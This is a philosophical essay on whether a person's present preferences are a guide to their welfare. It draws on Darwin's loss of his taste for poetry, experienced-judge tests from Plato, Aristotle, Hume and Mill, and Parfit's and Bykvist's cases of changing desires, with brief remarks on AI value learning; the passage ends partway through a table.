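# Changing tastes and whether present preferences are a guide to the good

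## The argument from lost tastes and the terms it uses

What people want and enjoy changes over a lifetime. Yet economists, philosophers and designers of AI systems often treat a person's present preferences as a guide to what is good for that person, and some treat them as settling the matter. The argument from lost tastes is an objection to this practice. It starts from the possibility that someone loses the ability to enjoy a good thing, stops wanting it, and so has no complaint to record. The argument concerns welfare, which is the word philosophers use for how well a life goes for the person living it.

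### Darwin's case

Charles Darwin noticed a change of this kind in himself. In 1876, at sixty-seven, he recalled in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958) that until the age of thirty or a little beyond he had taken great pleasure in Milton, Gray, Byron, Wordsworth, Coleridge and Shelley. As a schoolboy he would sit for hours in an old window of the school with Shakespeare's historical plays. He had also enjoyed pictures considerably and music a great deal. By 1876 he could not bear a line of poetry, and when he tried Shakespeare again he found it so dull that it nauseated him. Music mostly set him thinking about his work. Fine scenery still pleased him, though less than before. He still read history, biography and travel with as much interest as ever, and he listened to a great many novels, provided they ended happily.

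Darwin called the change a loss of happiness. He suspected that it had harmed his intellect, and thought it more likely to have harmed his moral character by weakening the emotional side of his nature. He blamed disuse. His mind had become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws" out of facts, and if he had his life again he would read some poetry and hear some music every week. This explanation was a guess, and one man's memory across some forty years is weak evidence for any theory of how people lose their tastes. There is better evidence for the change itself, because Darwin was already complaining eight years earlier, in a letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker of 17 June 1868, that he was "a withered leaf for every subject except science".

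### The argument and its vocabulary

The general argument runs as follows.

1. Enjoying a thing depends on a capacity, and people can lose capacities.
2. Some good things give enjoyment only to people who have the capacity for them.
3. Someone who has lost the capacity need not notice, because they get everything they still want.
4. So the fact that a person neither wants nor enjoys a thing is weak evidence that the thing is not good.
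5. So a method that infers what is good from present wants inherits the error.

People often use several of these words interchangeably in ordinary speech. A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another at a particular time. The time matters because Darwin delighted in Shakespeare as a schoolboy but at sixty-seven ranked him below a moderately good novel. A choice is an act, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices rather than from what the person says. Darwin's choice of Milton is a clear example, since he always took Milton on excursions during the voyage of the *Beagle* when he could carry only one book. Such inferences can be wrong, though. Someone who saw only that Darwin had taken down a volume of Shakespeare in old age would conclude that he had a taste for it, when he was in fact trying and failing to recover that taste.

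Wanting is being motivated to get or continue something, whether or not one enjoys it. Liking is the pleasure one takes in the thing while having it. Darwin's letter to Hooker shows the difference, since Handel's *Messiah* was the one piece he wanted to hear again, yet he expected to find his soul too dried up to appreciate it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that wanting and liking are also separable in the brain. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward areas never sought food, yet made the normal facial expressions of liking when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In another study, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too low to feel while insisting that both buttons on offer were worthless. What Robinson and Berridge call "wanting" is narrower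 than Darwin's wish to hear the *Messiah*, because cues can trigger it without any conscious desire. In either sense of wanting, what people pursue is an unreliable guide to what they like.

A capacity for enjoyment is the ability to take pleasure in a kind of thing when one has it. Liking something exercises this capacity, roughly as a performance exercises a skill. When Darwin was a young man at sea, he had no concerts to attend but could still have enjoyed one. By old age he had lost much of that capacity and would have got little from a concert, even if he had gone every night.

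### How far the steps hold

Capacities for enjoyment seem to be fairly specific, as the first two steps require. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* describes people with musical anhedonia, who get little pleasure from music but ordinary pleasure from food or sex. Some of them may never have had the capacity to enjoy music, so their condition alone does not show that anyone loses it. The review *Brain disorders and the biological role of music* gives evidence of loss, reporting that damage to particular regions of the brain can impair emotional responses to music specifically. Darwin's hypothesis was that disuse has the same effect, but nobody has shown this.

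Darwin is a poor illustration of step 3, the claim that a person who loses a taste need not notice, because he did notice. In an earlier passage of the autobiography he wrote of his "great regret". He remembered the old delight, tested himself on Shakespeare, and had a son who came home from the *Messiah* calling it tremendous. Without those reminders, he would have had the same shrunken tastes and no regret. The argument is really about people in that position. People who never notice a loss never write about it, so testimony like Darwin's cannot show how common they are.

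A calculation with invented figures illustrates what "weak evidence" means in step 4. Suppose that, among people whose capacity is intact, nine in ten enjoy a good thing and one in ten enjoys a worthless one. Indifference is then nine times as likely when the thing is worthless (0.9) as when it is good (0.1). Now suppose that half the population has lost the capacity and enjoys neither. The chance of indifference becomes 0.95 for the worthless thing and 0.55 for the good one, so the ratio drops from 9 to about 1.7. Enjoyment is still nine times as likely when the thing is good (0.45 against 0.05), so it is as strong evidence as before. For any such figures, the loss weakens only the evidence from indifference, as long as it removes enjoyment of good and worthless things at the same rate. On this reckoning, Darwin's pleasure in novels was as informative about novels as anyone's, but his nausea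 at Shakespeare was almost no evidence against the plays.

Darwin considered this kind of reasoning in connection with religion. Grand scenery had once convinced him that God exists, but it no longer did. He wrote that one might compare him to a man who has become colour-blind, whose failure to see red is no evidence against the universal belief that red exists. He accepted the form of the argument but rejected its application to God, because people do not all share an inward conviction that one God exists. Discounting Darwin's boredom with poetry likewise requires some independent reason to think that he was missing something in Shakespeare. The obvious one is the verdict of people who can still enjoy both Shakespeare and the alternatives, the experienced judges to whom John Stuart Mill appealed.

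For step 5, suppose a librarian in 1876 stocks Darwin's shelves according to which books he finishes. The librarian sends novels and no Milton. Every loan counts as a success because Darwin finishes the book, but he never spends the weekly hour on poetry that might have kept his taste for it alive. Value learning in AI has the same structure, in that a system infers what people value from their choices, ratings or words and then acts on it. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* describes much of the AI safety literature as treating preferences as a target to infer and then optimise, and warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term values.

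### Evidence of the good, or what makes it good

People rely on preferences for two reasons, and the argument applies differently to each. According to the evidential claim, people usually know what is good for them, so their preferences are evidence of it. According to the constitutive claim, being preferred is what makes a thing good for someone, so the preference is not evidence of some further good. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces a shift in economics from the first claim to the second. In 1920 A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist in states of consciousness and used desires, measured in money, to gauge those states indirectly. Later welfare economists, including John Harsanyi, made a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person.

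Lost tastes directly threaten the evidential claim. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, use this claim to defend cost-benefit analysis, which measures welfare by what people are willing to pay. They argue that economists need no theory of welfare as long as people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Daniel Hausman's version as three conditions: people have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, they competently evaluate what promotes their own welfare, and they choose with that welfare in view. The forgetful Darwin can know what is on at the theatre and aim to please himself, and still fail the second condition, competence, because he cannot judge what recovering the taste would be worth.

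The real Darwin chose sensibly, since in his state a novel gave him a better evening than *King Lear* would have. But his choices were no evidence of the value of being in a different state.

Hersch explains that Hausman checks the conditions by consulting platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to welfare and illness reduces it. It is hard to think of a platitude that would show whether a contented person has lost a taste. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare (2015)* objects more generally that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as evidence. Losing a taste without noticing is one specific way these preferences might be unreliable.

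*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes the evidential account from the constitutive claim, the view that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare. In its simplest form, the constitutive claim counts only present wants. On that view, poetry was good for Darwin because he wanted it, and it stopped being good for him when he stopped wanting it, so his indifference would not be an error. To count against this view, the argument needs a further premise, that something besides a person's present wants bears on how well their life goes. The main theories of welfare disagree about whether this premise is true.

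### What three theories must say about Darwin

Hedonism is the view that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist can grant the premise, since a pleasure that never happens lowers the total whether or not anyone misses it. Darwin was worse off if, as he believed, science and novels gave him less pleasure than science, novels and poetry would have. If the novels made up the difference, the hedonist has nothing to regret. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes a variant closer to desire theories, called preference-hedonism. On this view, pleasures have in common only that people want them while having them, and the more pleasant of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Its example compares an evening at a party with an evening with *King Lear*, and the schoolboy and the old man could rank those evenings in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

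Desire theory holds that a person's welfare consists in getting what they want. On this view, the real Darwin can be worse off because he wanted his old pleasures back and did not get them. The forgetful Darwin has no such regret, so this desire is not frustrated, and he resembles people with adaptive preferences, who have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Heathwood distinguishes a version of the theory that adds up satisfied desires across a life from one based on which whole life the person most wants to lead. On the adding version, the forgetful man's total could still be lower if no new wants replaced the old. On the whole-life version, his welfare depends on what he wants for his life, which may not include poetry.

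On an objective account, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. If appreciating art is one of those things, both Darwins are worse off, and the forgetful one's contentment does not change that. Defenders of such an account need to justify including art. They also need to specify whether the good lies in reading or in enjoying it, because if reading were enough, Darwin would have benefited from reading Shakespeare even while it nauseated him.

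### "Nothing is lost if nothing is missed"

That is the desire theorist's first reply. In support of it, Heathwood cites the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Heathwood writes that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that leave her "utterly unimpressed" and in which she will never take an interest. Ordinary attitudes also give the reply some support. Everyone lacks countless enjoyments, including the poetry of every language they cannot read, and few people think each gap harms them.

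The reply seems right against anyone who proposed to help Darwin by reading *Lear* to him. It is much less convincing against a proposal to restore his capacity to enjoy it, since he would then no longer be uninterested. Railton's qualification also matters here, because a contented man who became fully aware of what he used to feel at the *Messiah* might well find it attractive. A desire theorist who relies on that possibility has moved from present wants to wants under better information, and has granted the further premise in some form. One who considers only present wants can remain consistent, but must say that the forgetful Darwin lost nothing when he stopped enjoying music, so long as he got something else he wanted instead.

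### Learning, loss and mere change

Darwin described his change of taste as a loss, but a change of taste can also be learning, in which the person comes to appreciate more of what is there, or mere change, in which they appreciate something different that is no better or worse. How much the person enjoys something does not show which kind of change has occurred. Darwin, for example, came to enjoy the *Zoönomia*, a speculative work by his grandfather Erasmus, less because he saw more clearly what was in it. He greatly admired it as a student, but when he reread it ten or fifteen years later, he was disappointed that it held so much speculation and so few facts.

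Someone with a low opinion of Byron could tell the same story about the poetry, and a tolerant friend could say that a busy man in poor health had exchanged poems for novels. The librarian's record of loans would be the same whichever account was true. But the man's tastes for poetry, pictures and music all faded, and he did not enjoy Shakespeare when he tried him again. This looks more like the loss of a capacity than a series of separate changes of opinion, though it falls well short of proof.

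AI researchers face a version of this problem. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* examines how people's decisions about allocating kidneys shift over time. It separates "legitimate" changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might do better to ignore, and concludes that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. Evidence about changing tastes, whether it comes from philosophical argument, economic models, laboratories, patients or product trials, likewise needs to distinguish learning from loss, and both from changes that are neither.

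## Experienced judges as the test of better and worse pleasures

If Darwin's boredom with Shakespeare is almost no evidence against Shakespeare, we need evidence from someone else about how good Shakespeare is. The oldest proposal is to ask experienced judges, who know the disputed pleasures first-hand. Plato, Aristotle, David Hume and John Stuart Mill each defended something like it. They disagreed about what qualifies a judge, and only Mill said explicitly that the judge must still be able to enjoy both pleasures.

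### Plato's philosopher and Aristotle's sick palate

In Book IX of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates divide people into lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of gain. Each group says its own life is the most pleasant. Lovers of gain see no use in learning that does not make money, and lovers of honour see none in learning that brings no distinction. Socrates says the dispute is about which life is more pleasant, not which is nobler. He proposes to settle it by experience, wisdom and reason, and argues that the philosopher is the best judge by all three standards. Philosophers have tasted the pleasures of gain since childhood. They also know the pleasure of honour, because people honour anyone who succeeds in their own line. Only philosophers know the pleasure of learning the truth, so only they can compare all three pleasures, and they put learning first, honour second and gain last.

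Socrates also explains why other people do not notice what they lack. Someone who climbs from the bottom of a space to the middle, and has never seen the top, will believe they are at the top. In the same way, people who have known only pain and its relief mistake the relief for pleasure. This is an early version of the claim that a person can lack a good and have no complaint, although the people Plato describes never had the good.

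McAleer, in *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, doubts that the philosopher is qualified to judge pleasures. Plumbers and investment bankers also enjoy solving hard problems, and Plato himself describes a public so hostile to philosophers that they can hardly have enjoyed much honour. Book VI of *The Republic* raises a worse difficulty. Socrates compares desire to a stream that weakens in one channel when it flows into another, and concludes that a true philosopher will hardly feel bodily pleasure. Such a judge has experienced bodily pleasures but has lost much of his capacity to enjoy them, as Darwin lost his taste for poetry.

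Aristotle chose his judge for good character rather than breadth of experience. In the chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* headed *Pleasures differ according to the activities*, he observes that a man with a fever and a healthy man disagree about what is sweet. He holds that in all such matters things are as they appear to the good person, and that what corrupted people enjoy is pleasant only to them. The comparison with fever is persuasive because a doctor can diagnose a fever without asking what tastes sweet to the patient. It is much less clear how to diagnose a corrupted character without looking at what the person enjoys. Aristotle answers by asking which activities are proper to human beings and counting the pleasures that complete those activities as human pleasures in the full sense. That standard does not depend on anyone's taste, but it is an objective account of the good, so someone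 who already accepts it can apply it directly and hardly needs a judge.

In the same chapter, Aristotle hints at how people might lose a taste. Enjoying an activity makes a person better at it, and pleasure from another source interferes with it, so a lover of the flute cannot follow an argument while someone is playing. A person who greatly enjoys one thing may well practise everything else less and less, though Aristotle does not say that the neglected capacity is eventually lost.

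### Hume's true judge

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume keeps the comparison with fever and lists the qualities of a true judge of art: good sense, a delicate taste that notices small ingredients, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume insists that whether a particular person has these qualities is a question of fact, not taste, even though people may argue about it.

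Hume's illustration comes from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. The key is evidence of the tasters' ability that does not depend on anyone's palate. It also shows that each man missed what the other had tasted, which Hume passes over. But it is evidence only of their ability to detect tastes, since a man could detect leather infallibly and take no pleasure in wine.

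In Hume's story of the wine tasters, a key found at the bottom of the cask proves the tasters right. Poetry offers no such proof, so Hume relies on general rules drawn from works that people have long admired. To convince a bad critic, one states a rule, illustrates it with works the critic already enjoys, and then shows that it applies to the work he dismissed. The rules are weaker evidence than the key because they record what earlier judges liked. Still, the procedure is a reasonably fair way to reveal insensitivity, because it starts from what the critic himself enjoys rather than what his superiors enjoy.

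Hume also allows that some changes of taste are neither improvements nor declines. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and we have no standard for ranking these preferences, because they follow from temperament and time of life. This passage could be cited to support the view that Darwin simply exchanged poems for novels, but Hume is describing differences in how much people approve of a work, and Darwin's nausea at Shakespeare goes well beyond that.

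Hume's judges rank works of art, whereas Mill's rank pleasures, and the two rankings can differ. Hume remarks that only someone familiar with finer verse would find the rhythm of a common ballad harsh. That person may be right about the ballad and still miss the pleasure their neighbours get from it.

### Mill's test and the "tender plant"

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) defends hedonism against the charge that it is a doctrine fit for swine. Mill replies that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these judges would keep that pleasure even if it came with more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they are capable of enjoying, then in his view it is so superior in quality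 that quantity hardly counts.

Mill thinks it is beyond question that people who can enjoy both higher and lower pleasures prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, by which he means the intellect, the feelings and imagination, and the moral sentiments. Few people, he says, would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures. A satisfied fool may think himself better off than a dissatisfied Socrates, but the fool knows only one side of the comparison. Mill also distinguishes happiness from contentment, since a being with small capacities for enjoyment is the easiest to satisfy completely. If he is right, a person's contentment is a poor guide to how much good their life contains.

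Mill then considers people whose choices seem to contradict him. Some who are capable of the higher pleasures occasionally give in to temptation and choose the lower. Mill attributes this to weakness of character, and points out that people also ruin their health through indulgence while knowing that health is the greater good. A harder case is the many people who are enthusiastic about everything noble when young but become lazy and selfish as they age. They have known both kinds of pleasure and abandoned the higher, so by the basic test their choice seems to count as evidence that the lower is better.

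Mill denies that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones ever preferred the lower. He believes they had already become incapable of the higher ones. The capacity for nobler feelings is in most people "a very tender plant, easily killed", even by mere lack of nourishment. In most young people it dies quickly if their work and company don't exercise it. They then turn to inferior pleasures because those are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy. Fifteen years later, Darwin described such a loss in his autobiography and also proposed disuse as the cause.

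*Love, Poetry, and the Good Life* (Clark 2010) retells the crisis of 1826 from Mill's *Autobiography*. Mill stopped finding pleasure in the books, music and debate he once enjoyed, and Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. The episode supports the idea that capacities for enjoyment can fade and come back, but it is poor support for Mill's image of the capacity for nobler feelings as a tender plant. He was miserable and took pleasure in almost nothing, which sounds more like depression than like one taste fading from lack of use while others stay strong.

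### Evidence of quality, or its definition

Mill's readers disagree about whether the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better or is what "better" means. His wording suggests the second reading, because he introduces the test to explain what he means by a difference of quality. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, takes it as Mill's official definition. On this definition, experienced judges rank a higher pleasure above a lower one so strictly that the lower matters only when two options offer the same amount of the higher. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, also reads the test as a definition but thinks it is empty. A customer might find a good car by seeing what the local dealer drives, but the dealer's preference does not make the car good, and Mill never says what feature of a pleasure makes it better.

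Gibbs (1986, *Higher and Lower Pleasures*) argues that experienced judges' verdict only indicates a pleasure's quality. A consensus is made up of individual preferences. If the consensus created the quality, a judge would have to wait for everyone else's verdict to learn which of their own pleasures was better, like a voter who has to see the election result before deciding how to vote. Clark likewise calls the judges' authority "evidential, not constitutive", a distinction he credits to David Brink. Clark compares the judges to an oil painter who can see the difference between two whites that look alike to a layperson.

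The evidential reading seems better. Mill says that the same judges must decide which of two pains is more acute, and nobody supposes that a majority verdict makes a pain more acute. The choice of reading also affects how we can explain lost tastes. Suppose that everyone who can enjoy both poetry and novels comes to prefer novels. If the judges' preference defines quality, poetry has become the lower pleasure and there is nothing more to explain. If their preference is evidence of quality, the shift might reflect learning, a mere change in taste or widespread damage to people's capacities, and we would have to find out which.

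### Dismissing the dissenters

Another of Hauskeller's objections is that Mill argues in a circle. Mill tells us to find out which pleasures are higher by asking competent judges, but the only way Hauskeller can find in Mill to recognise those judges is that they prefer the higher pleasures. He also accuses Mill of contradicting himself by explaining choices of lower pleasures both by weakness of will, which leaves a person still able to appreciate the higher ones, and by the loss of that ability. This charge looks mistaken, because Mill applies the first explanation to people who lapse occasionally and the second to people who give up the higher pleasures altogether. But this defence makes the circle look worse, because the two explanations together cover everyone who chooses lower pleasures, so no pattern of choices could ever count against the higher ones.

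Suppose that of a hundred people who have known both poetry and card games, sixty now prefer poetry and forty prefer cards. If Mill excludes the forty because they must have lost the capacity for poetry, the vote for poetry is unanimous. Someone who favors cards could equally exclude the sixty because they must have forgotten how to enjoy a game, and get a unanimous vote for cards. But if someone found out, without looking at the votes, which of the hundred can still enjoy both, they might find twenty-five who prefer poetry and twenty who prefer cards. That majority would be narrow, but it would be a real result because the vote could have gone the other way.

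Mill is less guilty of disqualifying judges for their verdicts than Hauskeller claims. Mill requires judges to be equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and a person could meet that requirement and still prefer the lower one. He also lets the majority decide when qualified judges disagree. Hauskeller finds this inexplicable because, on his reading, Mill has already removed the defective judges, but it suggests that Mill did not mean to remove people for their verdict alone. Mill also writes only that it "may be questioned" whether anyone who could still enjoy both ever calmly preferred the lower, which is a conjecture that evidence could refute.

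Mill's claim that the capacity for higher pleasures is a "tender plant", easily killed by neglect, can also be tested. If he is right, people's pleasure in poetry should fade before their preference for it does. It should fade most in those whose work leaves no time for reading, and some of them should recover it when they have time and the right company. Mill collected no such evidence. If the only sign that someone has lost the capacity is that they disagree, using Mill's reply to dismiss them makes the test of experienced judges unfalsifiable.

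### What refined judges may have lost

Gibbs quotes the philosopher Alan Ryan on the opposite worry, that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume can estimate the pleasures of philosophy. Gibbs replies that one can assess a way of life without having lived it, given some acquaintance with its ingredients and with people who have. Karl Marx could see that factory workers in nineteenth-century England were miserable without being one. Socrates knew the pleasures of eating and drinking, and he knew Alcibiades, who lived for such things.

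Gibbs's answer is a fair reply to the complaint that the judge lacks experience, but it helps less when the judge has lost the capacity to enjoy something. A person who remembers enjoying dance tunes but now finds them tedious has to take other people's word for what there is to enjoy in them. The answer also loosens the test for everyone. Gibbs accepts that people without intellectual training can come to appreciate its worth by observing those who have it, so the fool might also claim to know both sides.

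The stronger version of Mill's test raises the same worry about bodily pleasures. Hauskeller points out that people who love Mozart sometimes choose sex over the opera, and Gibbs that a very hungry person rightly prefers a meal to metaphysics. Davies's *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures* suggests that Mill's claim is more plausible about capacities than about single occasions. On this reading, no amount of bodily pleasure would make up for permanently losing the ability to enjoy anything mental. But Davies would also refuse to become a robot with a rich mental life and no bodily pleasures. Hauskeller would turn down a fairy godmother's offer of every book ever written if it meant giving up bodily pleasures. Gibbs doubts that even Socrates would have chosen a year as a disembodied spirit over another year of ordinary human life.

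These refusals weaken Mill's ranking but support the argument from lost tastes. That argument requires only that a person who can enjoy both Shakespeare and novels is better placed than a person who can enjoy one, not that Shakespeare ranks above novels, and people who can enjoy both seem unwilling to give up either. This evidence is thin because it consists of three philosophers' reactions to imaginary offers, and Gibbs himself raises the possibility that people simply dislike exchanging a life they are used to. Davies adds that perhaps nobody can grasp how much pleasure "any amount" could be.

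Qualified judges may also be scarce. Mill mentions in passing that many people have tried and failed to combine the two kinds of pleasure. If cultivating one taste tends to weaken another, those who keep both will be few and perhaps untypical. Some later philosophers avoid the shortage by imagining an ideal adviser with full information.

### Two listeners

Suppose a novice scores pop songs 6 out of 10 for enjoyment and string quartets 2, while a trained listener scores pop songs 2 and quartets 6. The trained listener was once a novice who gave the same scores as this one, and so claims to know both points of view.

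Neither listener qualifies as a judge. The novice may have given quartets a 2 only because they cannot yet follow one, and the trained listener may have given pop a 2 only because they can no longer enjoy it. Their scores are mirror images, so if a 2 counts as a sign of incapacity, both are excluded, and if it counts as a fair verdict, both are admitted and their preferences cancel out. Admitting only the trained listener requires assuming that quartets are better, which is what the judges were supposed to establish. A third listener who scored pop 6 and quartets 7 would have a much better claim to be a judge, and that small preference would be stronger evidence than the trained listener's large one.

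The trained listener's history does not settle the matter either. Their rating may have fallen from 6 to 2 because they learned to hear a thinness that was always in the songs, or because years of neglect blunted their response to a beat and a chorus. Their taste could also have simply changed, like the move from Ovid to Horace. Or they may enjoy the songs as much as before, but give them a lower number because they have since discovered greater pleasures.

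An independent check for loss could not rely on the ranking of pop against quartets, because that ranking is in dispute. It would also have to apply the same standard to both listeners and both kinds of music. Part of the check could work like Sancho's key. Testers could play the trained listener a well-made pop song and a clumsy imitation. If the listener hears the difference and can point out faults that the novice then recognises, that is evidence of learning. If all pop now sounds the same to the listener, that is evidence of loss.

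Discrimination is not enough, because a person can hear every detail of a piece of music and take no pleasure in it. The check also needs signs of liking other than the listener's considered score, such as whether they smile or move to the beat when they do not know that anyone is watching. Evidence about causes would also help. Fading of the pleasure after an illness or long disuse would count in favour of loss, as would its return with treatment or practice. Some of this evidence comes from experiments on expertise and repeated exposure, and some from patients who have known both states.

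Even a perfect check would leave one difficult case. Training may have taught the listener to hear the faults in pop songs, and hearing them may have ended the pleasure. The check would then correctly show better discrimination and less enjoyment of the songs, so the listener would have both learned something and lost a pleasure. For a hedonist, the quartets exactly make up for the songs on these scores, since the total is 8 before and after. Someone who thinks accurate appreciation is good in itself could call the change an improvement. Experienced judges cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what welfare is.

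### The charge of snobbery

Clark sets out to answer the charge that Mill's preference for Wordsworth over the music hall, and for the debating society over the pub, may reveal only his upbringing and class. Millgram reports that some readers see Mill's ranking as nothing more than "Victorian middle-class snobbery and prudishness". Hume is open to the same suspicion, since his example of someone who would greatly admire a crude painting is "a peasant or Indian".

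People often learn to enjoy quartets through schooling and leisure that money buys, and the same schooling teaches them which preferences will earn them respect. Mill's test excludes preferences that come from a sense of moral duty, but not those that people hold for the sake of status.

One reply is that Mill's higher pleasures are much broader than high culture. Davies's example is an enjoyable evening out with friends. Gibbs observes that even push-pin, the children's game that Jeremy Bentham put on a level with poetry, is a higher pleasure in Mill's sense, because the players enjoy using their wits. The reply is right about Mill, but it abandons the ranking in dispute. Pop songs also engage the feelings and the imagination, so Mill's division between mental and bodily pleasures does not place quartets above them.

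Another reply to the charge of snobbery appeals to Mill's politics. He blamed people's occupations and company for destroying their capacity for nobler feelings, and he thought everyone born in a civilised country could have enough education to take an intelligent interest in art, nature and history. On this view, class deprives people of pleasures they could have had. That is hardly snobbish, although Mill could still have been wrong about which pleasures poorer people were missing.

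Hume would reply that prejudice does not last. A clique can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. This reply has some force, but the people who handed Homer down in each period were mostly the educated, who had learned from their predecessors what to admire, so their verdicts are far from independent.

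Millgram finds a more promising reply in Mill's own theory of science. Mill held that we can't rely on an observed regularity outside the conditions in which we observed it unless we can explain its causes. By that rule, the preferences of educated Victorians prove little about anyone else without a psychological explanation of why people prefer some pleasures to others. Millgram argues that Mill had such an explanation in associationism, the theory that pleasure spreads from one idea to others that experience has linked with it.

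One can accept the demand for an explanation without accepting associationism. Someone who ranks quartets above pop songs should be able to say what in a quartet gives pleasure to a listener able to appreciate it. They should also be willing to find out whether people from other backgrounds respond the same way after the same exposure. If judges from different classes can enjoy both kinds of music, and agree without knowing which answer carries prestige, snobbery is a poor explanation of their verdict. If they divide by background, the majority view may reflect little more than schooling.

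## Which of a person's changing desires count towards their welfare

A woman might prefer pop songs at twenty and quartets at fifty. A desire theorist does not have to decide which taste is better, because a desire can count towards her welfare without an expert's approval. But the theorist does have to say which of her desires count, and the obvious answers conflict.

Many changes of preference pose no problem for the theory because they come from new information about how to get something the person wanted all along. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli argue that sometimes the underlying desire itself changes. Someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant may not have learned anything new about firefighting.

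### Present, past and future wants

One option is to count only what a person wants now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If only present desires bear on his welfare, wrecking his chances of a respectable middle age does him no harm today, and at forty-five he will be badly off by a standard he had no reason to consider when he made his choices. *The Desire Machine* also points out that people work for what they want, so someone who stops wanting a thing becomes less likely to get it. Judged by the desires held before the change, almost every change of desire is therefore a mistake, and we should never have given up the desires we had as children.

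Other desire theorists count a desire only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, calls this version concurrentist. It works well for desires that are, in Parfit's phrase, conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they will still feel like swimming then, so they lose nothing by not swimming if the wish has passed. But many desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will fade. He also imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice. If a flood destroys the city after his death, his life's work was in vain, and one might say that his life went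 less well than people had thought. Parfit thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible, but a concurrentist has to deny it because he no longer has any desires when the flood comes.

If every desire a person has over a whole life counts, the flood can matter, but so can past desires that most people would rather not count. In another of Parfit's cases, a man wanted above all to be a poet between the ages of seven and twenty-four. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. Now he has no desire to write poems, though he thinks as highly of poetry as ever. If all his desires count equally, his seventeen years of wanting to be a poet give him a strong reason to write poems anyway. Parfit expects most of us to find this hard to believe.

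Weighing desires by their strength and duration gives worse results when a person's tastes change late in life. In a variant of the Venice case, a new passion makes the man lose interest in the city when he has only a few years to live. If his old desire had a strength of 10 and lasted fifty years, it would count for 500, while an equally strong new desire lasting five years would count for 50. By this measure, he would harm himself by cancelling his payments to the Venice fund, even though he no longer cares whether Venice sinks.

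Parfit objects to dropping past desires while still weighing present and future ones equally, because this abandons the reason for weighing them equally, which was that the date of a desire makes no difference. If a man may disregard what he used to want because he does not want it now, it is unclear why he must attend to what he will want later, which he does not want now either. Dropping past desires might also seem to mean disregarding the wishes of the dead. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that the reasoning for this conclusion is equivocal, though he also doubts Parfit's case for disregarding past desires.

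The would-be poet is an example of mere change, since he came to care about other things without changing his opinion of poetry. Other people lose a desire because they change their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks they can usually ignore the old desire, because it rested on an ideal they now reject. He makes an exception for changes that we regard as corruption. He remarks that judgement often deteriorates, and that many poets make worse and worse choices for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. But a person who believes their old ideals were better still holds those ideals, even if they care less. Similarly, a person who expects to grow wiser, and can foresee the particular conclusion they will reach, has in effect already reached it. So it is hard to hold one's new values wholeheartedly while regarding them as a decline, which may be one reason why people fail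 to notice such losses.

None of this helps much with the forgetful Darwin, who has lost his taste for poetry and does not remember having it. Counting his past desires doesn't help much either, even though he once wanted poetry a great deal, because a young man who wants to spend an evening reading Milton normally wants this only if he will still want it when the evening comes. A desire to remain a person who loves poetry would still count after the taste was gone, but people probably seldom form that desire until they are already losing the taste.

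### The philosopher and the fiddler

The remaining option is to judge each life by the desires the person would have while leading it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a philosopher who can take a post at Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She would prefer whichever life she chose. His other example is someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. He had already posed this case as a question about prudence in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006).

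The figures below are Bykvist's, though which life gets which figure is arbitrary. A positive number means that the person favours a life as a whole, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are indifferent.

| Choice | Person judging | Own life | Other life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| Career | Fiddler | 8 | 6 |
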